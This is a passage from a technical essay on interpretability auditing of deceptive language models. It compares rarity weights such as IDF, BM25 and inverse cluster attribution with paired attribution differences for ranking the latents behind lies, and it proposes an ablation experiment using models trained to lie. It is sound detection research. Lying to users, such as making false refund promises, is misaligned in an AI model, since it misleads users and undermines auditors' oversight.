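Suppose an auditor has 12 clusters, one per behavior. With natural logarithms, a neuron in one cluster has a weight of 1.79, a neuron in six has 0.54, and a neuron in all twelve has −0.08. The negative weight ranks a neuron that helps every behavior below neurons that affect nothing. The count also ignores strength, so a neuron just above the 20% threshold counts as much as the most influential one.

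More clusters give finer weights, but only if the clusters are well chosen. Chen and colleagues make one cluster per question, and their school-subject dataset has 552 questions, 100 of them on biology. If the count covers all 552, a neuron that affects every biology question and nothing else has a weight of 1.70, while a neuron that affects a single question has a weight of 5.62. In an audit where 40% of the transcripts contain lies, the method would remove a latent that contributed to every lie because it would exceed the 30% limit, so an auditor should count behaviors rather than prompts.

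But the list of behaviors is then short, and its composition matters a lot. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two behaviors, and the same "provocative" latent ranked first for both. With two clusters, the formula gives a latent in both a weight of −0.41 and a latent in only one a weight of zero, so it would rank their most influential latent last and leave the others tied.

Related behaviors cause a similar problem. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) compares the 50 neurons most important for safe answers in general with the 50 most important for prompts about suicide, and finds an overlap of 66%. If the auditor lists both as separate behaviors among the twelve, the shared neurons' weight falls from 1.79 to 1.39 just because of how the list divides safety. Merging the two would avoid this but hide a real difference, since the most important neuron for general safety wasn't in the top 500 for suicide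 prompts.

### Whether any unit serves only one task

A rarity weight makes most sense if a model has units that serve only one behavior. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for such units on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They used attribution to list the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of its lists.

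They define three measures. Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random set ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{nothing ablated}}}$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when its own circuit is ablated, $\Delta_A^A$, minus the average loss from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits:

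$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, the only model also tested with SAE latents. The gap is a share of the task's original accuracy.

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

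Large components recur in nearly every example of a task, but they matter just as much to other tasks. Neurons and latents are much more specific to a task, but most of those on one example's list recur in fewer than half of the task's examples. For latents, necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 on four of the tasks and near zero on the other two.

Even the latent circuits weren't exclusive to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% on these four tasks, though some of that loss may come from ablating latents at all, regardless of which ones.

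Selecting latents that recur across a task can also miss the ones that determine the model's answer. In one task, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. Ablating the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own list of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that determine the name vary between examples. An auditor who keeps only the latents common to many lies could likewise end up with latents that encode the format of the lies.

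These results suggest that weighting by an inverse count would often make little difference or favor the wrong components. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except for two sets of science questions from the same source, so nearly every neuron in a circuit would have the same weight and the ranking would barely change. Circuits of large components overlap a lot, so the weight would change their ranking considerably. But ablating the components that two tasks shared did the most damage on every task except addition, and ablating the components exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks about as much as that task. The models have at most four billion parameters and none of the tasks concerns safety, so the results might not hold for deception.

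### What a paired difference already removes

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method subtracts a latent's attribution for an aligned completion from its attribution for a misaligned one. It removes two kinds of generic latent without using a rarity weight.

The first kind hardly varies between prompts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 such neurons in a small Qwen model. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. One neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, so inverse cluster attribution would give it a weight of −0.10. Attribution based on mean ablation already gives such a neuron a score near zero, because its value is close to its average. Chen and colleagues measure contributions from a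 baseline of zero, which may be partly why they need the inverse term.

The second kind varies but contributes equally to both completions, so its attributions cancel. In this invented example, each attribution is for either a lie or an honest answer to the same prompt, and the count covers 12 behaviors.

| Latent | Lie | Honest answer | Difference | Behaviors influenced | Weight | Difference × weight |
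|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 12 | −0.08 | 0 |
| What the user believes | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| False promises of refunds | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.54 |

The subtraction alone removes the punctuation latent. The weight only moves the latent for the user's beliefs below the other remaining latent, although ablating the beliefs latent should reduce the lie's advantage in log-probability five times as much as ablating the other. Multiplying by ordinary IDF could have the same effect, since the beliefs latent is probably active in many conversations.

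A rarity weight could still help when the pairs differ in something besides the behavior. If the lies are longer than the honest answers, a latent for length survives the subtraction. If it also survives for flattery and refusal, counting the behaviors in which each latent appears would reveal it, but matching the completions for length would be more direct. With only 35 pairs, some differences may also be due to chance. Dividing each latent's average difference by its standard error would address that better than a rarity weight, which doesn't measure how much the attributions vary.

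### Shared latents that deception needs

To deceive someone, a model may have to keep track of what is true and what that person believes. It needs the same information to teach or to correct a mistake. A latent that supplies this information could be indispensable to deception and still have a low weight, because each additional use raises the count and lowers the weight.

Whether that penalty is appropriate depends on the auditor's goal. An auditor who plans to remove latents from a deployed model has good reason to avoid shared ones. *Tripwire* (2026) criticizes existing methods for confusing safety-specific neurons with generally important ones, because changing generally important neurons makes the model less useful without making it safer. But an auditor who wants to explain a lie needs the shared latents on the list.

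In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran attribution on ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that often mattered together. Seventeen "always on" neurons were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. As a reasonable compromise, the researchers left these out of the groups but kept them active when testing whether a group was enough to preserve a prediction. An auditor could similarly report a latent's effect and the number of behaviors it influences in separate columns, instead of multiplying them.

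Their results also show why ablating one unit at a time can underestimate necessity. Six neurons make the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The other neurons in the same layers, except for the "always on" ones, had already been ablated. Removing any one of the six then hardly changed the predictions, but removing all six changed them drastically. A latent for deception with several substitutes would likewise look unnecessary if it were ablated alone.

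It is also easy to overestimate how specific a latent's effect is. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one safety latent by five, which raised the reward model's scores for chosen answers by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. But the latent was nearly inactive on the chat pairs, so multiplying its activation there barely changed it. The test therefore mostly confirms where the latent is active. Adding the same amount of the latent's direction to both sets would test whether it affects only safety.

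### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have multiplied latent attributions by IDF or BM25 for a safety behavior and tested the ranking by intervention. Three papers each do part of this. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) uses IDF in an attribution score for neurons in models that process images and text, but the IDF measures the rarity of words in the reference answers, not of neurons. *S³-Attention* (2026) weights features by IDF to retrieve relevant passages from long texts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks latents by how much more often they are active on a task than on neutral prompts, then discards those that barely change the output when steered.

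The experiment would need models with a known bad behavior. The four open models in which Vetter and colleagues steered emergent misalignment in both directions would be a good start. Pando lacked a rare behavior, so researchers should also add a model trained to lie in, say, one conversation out of a thousand. They would then collect pairs of completions to the same prompts for this behavior and at least a dozen others, including ordinary ones such as translation, and set aside half of the pairs for testing.

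They would then rank latents by

- the paired attribution difference alone;
- the difference multiplied by IDF, counted over ordinary conversations;
- the difference with BM25's saturation and IDF;
- the difference multiplied by inverse cluster attribution, counted over the other behaviors;
- the difference multiplied by the same IDFs, shuffled at random among the latents.

The shuffled weights would show whether any improvement comes from rarity itself. BM25 needs a small change because attributions can be negative. With $k_1 = 1.2$, an attribution of −1.2 would make the formula divide by zero. Researchers would have to apply the saturation to the attribution's absolute value and then restore its sign.

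For each ranking, they would ablate the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 latents together, replacing their activations with values from other prompts, as Yavuz did. They would measure how much the lie's log-probability advantage falls on the held-out pairs. They would also generate new answers to see how often the model still lies, and test the other behaviors for side effects.

Rankings should be compared at equal side effects, not at equal numbers of latents. Suppose ablating the top 50 latents by attribution alone removes 80% of the lies and lowers accuracy on other tasks by ten points, while ablating the top 50 with IDF removes 50% and lowers accuracy by four. If ablating only the top 20 by attribution alone also removes 50% and lowers accuracy by three points, IDF has made the ranking worse, even though the weighted list looks more precise at 50 latents. Chen and colleagues didn't report what happens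 when fewer neurons are ablated without the inverse term, so their results don't rule this out.

Researchers should repeat the test with 1, 5 and 35 pairs. Rarity weighting is most likely to help when there are too few pairs for chance differences to average out. If IDF doesn't beat both plain attribution and the shuffled weights even with a single pair, there is little reason to combine it with attribution.
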